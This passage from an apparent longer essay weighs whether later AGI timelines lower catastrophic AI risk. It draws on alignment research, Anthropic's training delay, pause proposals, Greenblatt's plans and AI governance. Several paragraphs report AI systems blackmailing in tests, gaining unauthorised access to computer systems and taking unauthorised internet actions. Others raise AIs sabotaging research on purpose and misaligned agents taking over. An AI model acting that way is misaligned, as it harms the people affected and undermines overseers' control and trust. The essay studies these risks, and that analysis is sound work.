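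Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind met a similar difficulty in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which studied example answers that one model had written to train another. Replacing the answers in certain examples with ones from a different model stopped the second model from resorting to blackmail in a test, but deleting those examples did not. The researchers still do not know which features of the remaining examples pass the behaviour on.

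Failures also occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By May, Anthropic had already been applying the methods described by Kutasov and colleagues to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards.

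### Why these results don't give a yearly rate

If McAleese's estimate was right, the risk from a superintelligence should have fallen from 50% in 2022 to 46% in 2026. No test of current models could show whether the risk fell by that much, fell to 35%, or stayed the same. A drop in blackmail from 65% to 19% is a large improvement, but nobody knows how to convert it into a change in the probability of catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues say that models are not yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic, and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved.

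In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. If current alignment methods stop working on more capable systems, several years of good results may have lowered the risk from superintelligence very little.

In about a year, researchers found a specific failure, worked out much of its cause and greatly reduced it. They also learned that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it. Another year would probably produce more results like these, so assuming that it wouldn't reduce risk at all looks too pessimistic. Whether it would reduce risk by a tenth of a percentage point or by several points depends mostly on how much of this work will still apply to a superintelligence.

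Changes in researchers' own estimates don't measure the rate either, because research can make AI safer while also showing that alignment is harder than people thought. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 60% risk. Their p(doom) is 40%. A year of research then lowers the risk by two percentage points in both cases but also convinces them that alignment is 75% likely to be hard. Their p(doom) rises to 48%, but it would have risen to 50% if they had seen the same evidence without the research reducing the risk.

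## Whether the time comes before or after capable AI exists

McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year gives a year of alignment research in 2026 the same value as the last year before superintelligence. The later year may be worth much more, because researchers would have very capable AI to study and to help with the research. If so, how much a longer timeline should lower someone's p(doom) depends on whether the extra years come before or after capable AI exists. Five more years before it exists might reduce the risk less than one more year afterwards.

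### Research with capable AI at hand

Researchers who study a model that is bad at deception can learn only a limited amount about whether a highly capable AI would deceive its developers. They have to guess less about which findings will carry over when the systems they study are more like the dangerous ones.

Capable AI could also do much of the research. Suppose it eventually makes alignment researchers five times as productive, and a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the company stops improving its models today and lets the rival catch up, it gets six months of research at today's pace, compared with two and a half years' worth if it stops once it has the more capable AI. It can use its lead only once, so on these assumptions it should wait until it has that AI before stopping.

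But the same AI would speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If both kinds of research go five times as fast and nobody slows down, alignment researchers do five times as much each month but have a fifth as many months, so they gain nothing. Time after capable AI exists is valuable mainly when developers hold capabilities roughly constant and keep using AI for safety work. Learning only that AGI is further away gives no reason to expect them to do that.

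The factor of five is only an illustration, and it may be far too high for the hardest problems. Claude succeeded as an automated researcher on faults that could be measured with a test score. When people have to check the work themselves, it can go no faster than they can check it, however many AIs are helping. An AI with aims of its own might also do the work badly on purpose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now accepts a version of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wanted to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

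### A later date with less time at the end

Someone who expects AGI later can't assume that people will also have longer between AGI and superintelligence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra shows how much views of takeoff can differ even when the date is the same. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how much progress those fields would make in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

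People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would make itself unfathomably superhuman within months, and would then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI can't speed up its own development that much until it has also automated the physical work behind it, so the world takes a few years to become unrecognizable. She suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would go only modestly faster than before. People with any of these three views could give 2028 as their date for AGI.

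Cotra adds in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect AGI later. If AI does little to speed up AI research, AGI will arrive later and takeoff will be slower. Someone who lengthens their timeline for that reason can reasonably expect more time during takeoff. This is the slower approach that Seth Herd hoped for in 2024.

Other reasons for a longer timeline don't have this effect. If AGI is late because researchers first have to find a new method, they might find it when companies own far more computing power than today, and takeoff could be faster as a result.

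Suppose alignment researchers do one unit of work a year from the start of 2027, and five units a year once AGI exists. If AGI arrives at the start of 2031 and superintelligence three years later, they do 4 units before AGI and 15 after it, or 19 in total. If AGI arrives at the start of 2036 and superintelligence six months later, they do 9 units before AGI and 2.5 after it, or 11.5 in total. Both AGI and superintelligence come later in the second case, yet researchers are less prepared for superintelligence. If AGI only doubled their pace, they would do 10 units in either case.

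Dates from different people are also hard to compare because people can mean different things by AGI. Cotra thinks that those with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are more likely to mean a mild form of it, which makes their takeoff look longer than it is. Someone whose date is a few years later may be describing a more capable system, with less time left after it arrives.

### Why AI 2040 puts the pause late

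The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how governments could deliberately add time late in AI development. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

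Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the timing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments let companies build more capable systems in the early 2030s, under a limit that both countries raise together, instead of holding AI at its 2030 level for ten years. They pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the top human geniuses. These systems then work on alignment until people trust them, around 2040. Alexander gives this stage about ten years, though the scenario's dates leave only about five.

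If the governments paused at once, alignment researchers would have only the weaker models of 2030 to help them. If they paused much later, the AI might already be beyond human control. Alexander argues that AI at the level of top humans would be similar enough to current models for today's imperfect alignment methods to more or less work. If the methods failed, people could still contain it, unlike a superintelligence. The plan is therefore to pause when AI is about as useful as it can be while people could still survive if it were misaligned.

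Alexander writes of investing tens of billions of researcher-years in alignment. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each tenfold increase in total work helps about equally. If so, the hoped-for growth from a thousand researcher-years to ten billion would help about seven times as much as a single tenfold increase. Realistic growth in the number of human researchers would provide at most two or three tenfold increases.

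The limited time available is another reason to spend it where it does the most good. Alexander thinks an agreement between the two countries would probably collapse within fifty years, and the group calculates that a secret project using hidden chips could reach a dangerous level after somewhat more than a decade. Alexander also expects other threats, such as engineered pandemics, to add up during the delay. He concludes that governments should plan to get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

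The weakest part of the plan is that it relies on AIs to do the research, and those AIs may be misaligned. Alexander acknowledges this and says that much of the early work would go into making them trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. If that work fails, billions of researcher-years might produce many convincing papers without solving alignment.

### How waiting can come too late

To stop at the right level, developers have to recognize it when they reach it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

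AI capabilities are currently hard to measure precisely. METR's 95% range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that, at the pace METR measured in November, AI would take about 13 months to get from the bottom to the top. A developer who planned to stop at a particular level of capability could easily pass it before tests made this clear.

People also can't slow AI development late unless they have prepared to do so. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole industry deliberately. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. One of the employees, Ilya Sutskever, added that people have to build these tools before they need them. This preparation would take some years, and a longer timeline would help provide them.

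Some forecasters think the late period has already begun. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives early 2028 as a possible median for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. Jurkovic thinks that in many of the futures where companies fail to solve alignment during takeoff, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within the same period and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who shares these forecasts has little reason to save a pause for later.

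In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, although in its scenario companies keep building more capable systems into the 2030s. The two positions are compatible because the scenario assumes an agreement that lets the US and China stop together later. No such agreement exists, and Lifland wants a pause now partly to allow time to negotiate one. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

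### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, had earlier estimated how much the risk depends on what people do near the end. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, the last of which is Plan E:

| Plan | Who acts, and how | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate closely, invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow | 10 years |
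| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead on alignment | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support | No fixed period |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | No fixed period |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A has other large advantages besides time, so dividing the 68-point difference by ten years would overstate the value of each year, at almost seven points, or about seven times McAleese's rate. Under Plan A, governments care enough about safety to make everyone wait, and they fund a great deal of research. Plans D and E differ mainly in effort, since under Plan D a small team is trying to reduce the risk.

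The ten years in Plan A are also years of slow, controlled takeoff, when people already have capable AI. If AGI arrived ten years later than expected and companies then rushed through takeoff with almost no work on safety, they would still be in Plan E. Research done during the wait might have lowered the risk below 75%, but Greenblatt's figures give no reason to think the risk would be close to 7%.

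Longer timelines can lower an estimate like this if they make a better plan more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world will end up in either Plan A or Plan E, and that someone who gives Plan A a 20% chance estimates the takeover risk at 61.4%. If a later date for AGI convinces them that Plan A has a 30% chance, their estimate falls to 54.6%. To justify such a large revision, they would need to give a reason to believe that governments would use the added years to reach an agreement.

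Greenblatt concluded in October 2025 that people should focus on improving the outcome under Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. In Plan C the company has only months to spend, so what a delay of a few weeks achieves matters a great deal.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic provided a test case a year later, when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it.

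The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated from its model that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. At McAleese's rate, a delay that short would lower the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The two numbers differ so much because the six-week delay applies to only one training run. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime with the models they already have, and in January they can train the new model using whatever they have learned since November. They lose six weeks of help from a better model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, they lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

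Amodei also proposed a waiting period, in which a company may not use a new and significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such rules would delay superintelligence, while Lifland gave figures for two earlier milestones:

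| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait sets progress back more than a six-week delay to a single run because it applies again to each new model. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, though. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the 37-day delay in the model. Gould and Bostock explain that the total is smaller because researchers keep using the best model they are still allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

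All these figures come from one group's forecasting model, which had badly underestimated the speed of progress only weeks earlier, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. But whatever the exact figures, the delays are short because slowing one step of AI development achieves little if the other steps continue.

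The six-week delay could still make AI safer, however soon dangerous capabilities arrive, if Anthropic uses it to secure its models against theft and to align the next one better. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay. Another wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. In that case the delay might slow the company down very little.

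Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the measures proposed so far wouldn't gain that much time, since 126 days is only about a third of a year. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

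## What added time does for governance

If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take an international agreement, the value of extra years depends partly on what governments do with them. Legislators could use the time to draft laws and correct the ones that don't work. Regulators could hire people who understand AI and learn to check what companies tell them. Rival states could negotiate limits and work out how to verify compliance. Smaller accidents might also alert the public to the danger before a large one happens.

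Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Garrison Lovely in 2025 that AI governance was improving slowly. She thought that pace would be adequate if there was plenty of time, but probably not otherwise. Anyone who shares this view has a good reason to lower their p(doom) when AGI seems further away, provided that governance keeps improving.

In the same set of interviews, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, said he expects international coordination to take decades, so he considers even distant AI urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039. If coordination takes twenty years, governments would have to start by 2030 to be ready by 2050, and would have had to start by 2019 to be ready by 2039.

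### Warnings from smaller incidents

Governments often act only after something has gone wrong, so one argument that longer timelines reduce risk is that they allow more small failures to happen before a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith relied on such warnings for one of the six probabilities in his 2022 report. He estimated a 65% chance that misaligned AI would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, if the earlier steps in his argument had happened. He left a 35% chance that it wouldn't, largely because he expected a good number of smaller failures first and thought people might respond to them.

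If the absence of warnings raised the 65% to 100%, his overall estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8%. That exaggerates the effect on this step, because warnings were only one of his reasons for the 35%. But warnings could also make companies less willing to release flawed systems, or help people contain a disaster once it began, and those effects belong to other steps in his calculation.

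One critic told Carlsmith that if dangerous systems became possible by 2035, there would be few warnings and probably none. The critic expected takeoff to be too fast and institutions to be no more competent than during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if warnings came, the critic expected people to patch over the problems while the subject became a partisan fight. Carlsmith replied that he expected warnings whether the systems arrived before or after 2035, and that early arrival need not mean a fast takeoff.

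Carlsmith has turned out to be right on the first point. Warnings have come despite short timelines. By April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it could exploit security weaknesses in software. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident followed, in which nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

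There may still be too little time to respond, though. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Congress can take several years to pass a law, but the US government issued an executive order on 2 June. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the order requires officials to assess new models and allows 30 days for security analysis before the most powerful ones are generally released. That is fast for a government, but a company can keep using a model to build its successor while the public waits. Amodei welcomed the order but still thought early policy responses were at least a year behind the technology.

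A later date for AGI would not necessarily give governments more time between warning and danger, because the delay could come before the warning. Suppose METR's time horizon has to double six times between the first serious warning and AI that could cause a catastrophe. That would take about 22 months at the pace METR measured in November 2026, and almost three and a half years at the older pace of one doubling every 210 days. But if AI stalls for five years before the first warning and then advances at the November pace, governments would still have only 22 months.

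### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. It planned to apply the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems from 2 August 2026, about 26 months later. These systems are used in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before the deadline and moved it to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment was meant to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged problems in putting the Act into practice.

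The first group of duties will apply about 42 months after the EU adopted the law. In the example above, that would use up all the time that slower AI progress added. If AGI comes two years later than expected but the rules slip by 16 months, society gains only eight months under those rules.

The postponement is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it looks, because a company could follow every rule on AI in hiring and still lose control of a superintelligence. The Act sets separate requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, spelled out in a code of practice, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The postponed rules could also improve if officials use the extra 16 months to fix the problems that led to the delay.

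The same amendment banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date for the ban, about four months after the amendment came into force. European legislators can evidently act quickly against a harm that people can already see, but it is much harder to get them to act as quickly against one that nobody has experienced.

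### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can change their rules faster than legislatures can, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was meant to take advantage of this. It set out levels of dangerous AI ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

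Anthropic knew that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough to require them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. This is close to Toner's hopeful case, in which politics catches up while the technology develops.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It explained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that regulation was not progressing "organically" as AI became more capable. The company also argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace (Anthropic, 2026).

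Anthropic had also expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies ended, including a trial in a real laboratory, more powerful models were available. Slower progress would clearly help here, because a year-long study is far more useful to a regulator if people are still using the models it describes when it comes out.

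People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The original policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, and a later version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

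Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a significant lead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither is likely to come up often, because significant leads are rare and a single careless competitor rules out the second.

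Anthropic's six-week training delay in November shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if needed. But the delay is a poor basis for forecasting 2035. Anthropic's policy lasted less than two and a half years before the company removed its most important commitment, and a voluntary delay is even easier to abandon.

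### What the newer laws and agreements require

Governments did make some progress during the same period. The three best-known results, which differ considerably in content, are California's 2025 law SB 53, the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026.

| Measure | Who has obligations | What they agreed or have to do | What is missing |
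|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and submit regular risk reports | Any power for the state to block a model |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents | Any limit on what either side builds |
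| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Accept outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |

SB 53 is the only one of these that is legally binding. Amodei, whose company supported it, explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. The idea was to make companies disclose what they were doing, then use that evidence to write stricter laws. He now wants the government to require outside testing of powerful models and to be able to block unsafe ones, as it can with aircraft.

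If Amodei is right, a year added before the risks became visible would have helped legislation less than a year added now. The argument applies best to technical rules. But a government can train inspectors or start talking to a rival before it knows exactly what a dangerous model will look like, and Krueger thinks this slow work should already be under way.

A disclosure law is valuable mainly if stricter laws follow, and it may not last until they do. Lotz describes a continuing argument in Washington over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. Toner's hopeful case assumes that governance keeps improving, but opponents can also use the added time to repeal or override existing laws.

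The American announcement of the US–China dialogue calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which makes it sound more ambitious than it is. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and that China's version of the announcement says "AI". The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

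A channel for incidents is still worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. If the United States and China took as long to get from a channel to limits on AI, they would agree on those limits in 2035. They might be quicker. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, says in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that China's leaders understand the dangers much better because many of them are engineers. But an agreement also needs ways to check compliance, and these took American and Soviet negotiators years to work out, even though missile silos are easier to count than training runs.

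The Paris Call adds little to AI governance. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), a report by The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, but they promised outside testing "where appropriate", so each company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

### The 2024 safety plan two years later

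*Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, is a rare attempt to compare how people in AI safety expected to use their time with what happened. Its author had helped write an early proposal for policies like Anthropic's. As the author understood it, the 2024 plan was to buy time through voluntary commitments, build AI that could do useful research without being too dangerous, and use that AI to solve the remaining technical and political problems. One reader objected that this was the plan of one group of organisations, not the whole field.

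| What the plan relied on in 2024 | What the author found in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies would commit to pause if their models became truly dangerous | Most policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had weakened its own |
| There would be enough time for the plan to work | AI might fully automate coding by 2028 |
| Political support for safety measures would grow | The US administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had antagonised allies |
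| Improvised alignment methods would work on AI that could help with research | They had worked better than some people expected |

The commitments, which were supposed to provide the time for everything else, failed most clearly. AI progress had also been fast, but the commitments and the political support did not fail simply because time ran out. *Have we already lost?* blames much of the political failure on the 2024 American election. An extra year under the same administration might not have changed much.

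A ten-year delay would include at least two more presidential elections. Someone who thinks, like the author, that the current administration is unusually hostile to AI safety can reasonably expect a later one to be better on average. That is a reason to lower an estimate of catastrophe even if nobody makes better plans. The improvement is uncertain, though. One reader feared that AI would become a partisan issue before the 2028 election, with at least one party in favour of building it quickly.

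*Have we already lost?* concluded that the situation was worse than in 2024 but not lost. Part of the reason was that fast progress had made the dangers concrete, and people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments. American voters in both parties also seemed to want AI to slow down, though mostly out of concern about jobs and electricity. Government AI safety institutes had survived, and many had grown.

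Later events support the point about concrete dangers. The American executive order, the dialogue with China and the Paris Call all came within seven months of the review. In his November essay, Amodei mentions a White House accord that encourages companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. None of these would stop a company from building a dangerous system, but together they are more than the author had reason to expect in April.

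### How long timelines change the pressure to act

Faster progress may therefore have helped politically, and slower progress could hurt. If officials come to believe AGI is decades away, they have less reason to spend money or political support on preparing for it. In an extreme case, AGI arrives five years later but governments also start preparing five years later, so they have no more time to prepare than before.

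Some evidence suggests that this happens. Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the warnings after GPT-5 came out in 2025. Less than a year later, after Mythos, the same administration ordered officials to assess powerful models before release. The timing fits, but a model that can break into computer systems is a national security problem no matter how far away AGI is.

The effect on an estimate could be large. In the simplified example based on Greenblatt's plans, cutting the chance of close government cooperation from 20% to 15% would raise the takeover risk by 3.4 percentage points, which would offset the reduction in risk from more than three years of alignment research at McAleese's rate.

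Shorter timelines don't always make people more careful. The EU postponed its AI rules in July 2026 while AI was accelerating. Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in February, shortly before forecasters shortened their timelines. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". When powerful AI seems close, governments have more reason to regulate it and companies have more reason to race. A belief in longer timelines may weaken both pressures, and these few cases can't show which effect is larger.

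Emphasising the earliest plausible dates for AGI can counter complacency for a while, but forecasters lose credibility if those dates pass without it. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2027 and the public hears only the year, the forecaster has an 80% chance of appearing wrong. Officials may then ignore later warnings, including those from people who never gave an early date. Krueger's argument for urgency avoids this problem because it depends on how long governments need to prepare, so another year without AGI is not evidence against it.

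## How delay can leave risk unchanged or raise it

Extra years before AGI bring their own dangers, even if governments and researchers use the time well. A nuclear war could happen, computing power will grow, and less careful developers may catch up with the leaders. Some of these dangers should affect a person's p(doom), while others matter only for deciding whether to wait.

### State risk and step risk

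In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, such as having no defence against large asteroids. Step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow just because the transition comes later.

McAleese counts superintelligence as a step risk because, soon after its creation, either it will have caused a catastrophe or people will have an aligned system powerful enough to remove most other dangers. One reviewer of the report saw no reason to assume that an aligned superintelligence would cut those other dangers to zero. Another reader suggested that governments whose interests conflicted with the system's might go to war against it. If these critics are right, an early superintelligence would remove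 less state risk, so delaying it would add less risk.

### McAleese's break-even test

A year's delay gives alignment researchers another year, which McAleese thinks lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. It also exposes humanity to another year of the dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have removed. By McAleese's test, delay lowers total existential risk if the yearly fall in AI risk exceeds the yearly rise in the other risks.

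McAleese takes the other risks from Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe. The last column below spreads each one evenly over a century.

| Danger | Ord's estimate per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.003% in total |
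| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.033% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

The first three rows are state risks that total about 0.003% a year, and the benefit of delay outweighs them by roughly 300 to one. The last three are mostly step risks from future technologies. They total about 8% a century, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI, and the benefit of delay still outweighs them by about eleven to one.

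That margin depends on the one percentage point. The health-economics modeller's simulation implied a reduction of only about 0.1 points a year, which would make the test almost a tie. The even spread is also unrealistic for risks that jump at a particular time. If small groups become able to engineer a deadly pandemic in 2035, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2034 adds little danger, but delaying it to 2036 adds a great deal.

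*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a more exact test, which multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of surviving the AI. Waiting improves the overall odds only while the chance of a safe arrival grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk. A fall in AI risk from 50% to 49% raises the chance of a safe arrival from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%. Suppose research removes the same share of the remaining AI risk each year, taking it from 50% to 0.1% over fifty years. With Ord's figures, waiting then improves the odds for about 34 years, until AI risk is down to about 0.7%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

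Another argument concerns the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may face only the AI risk, and an aligned system could then help protect against dangerous biology and nanotechnology. If it comes last, humanity has to survive those technologies and then AI. McAleese replies that hurrying AI leaves less time to work on alignment, which could cancel the benefit. Governments could instead slow the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, though McAleese admits that the necessary coordination may be hard.

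These other risks don't directly make an *AI* catastrophe more likely, and human extinction from another cause, such as an asteroid, would rule one out. So a person whose p(doom) covers only AI can leave these figures out, except where the risks affect AI indirectly. McAleese thinks a war between great powers or severe climate change could make countries less willing to cooperate on AI, and that effect would belong in the estimate.

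### State risk from AI itself

AI may have a state risk of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company during takeoff. In the model, every month that people use a capable AI gives it another chance to act against their intentions. Each advance to a stronger system adds a separate danger, which depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Slowing down therefore prolongs the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

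Gan works with cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly risks. A total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a 75% chance corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Suppose that in an 18-month takeoff, half of that total comes from months of use and half from advances. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead and nobody does any extra safety research, the half from use doubles and the half from advances stays the same. The total rises to about 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%.

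Safety research can more than reverse this. In one of Gan's scenarios, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a while and then develops AI at the original pace, which makes the chance of catastrophe 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the size of the improvement depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

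Gan's argument is mainly about the period after capable AI exists, when a pause could do the most good, or the most harm if companies waste it. Extra years before AGI only prolong the dangers of the weaker AI people already have.

### Growth and existential risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a broader case against slowing down. They first assume that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity is passing through a dangerous stage on the way to a safer one, faster progress then lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous stage. A risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 10% over 50 years and about 5% over 25. If progress stops for good during the dangerous stage, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

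Their second reason is that richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first as technology advances, then fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. In one worked example, a sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to a little under 66%.

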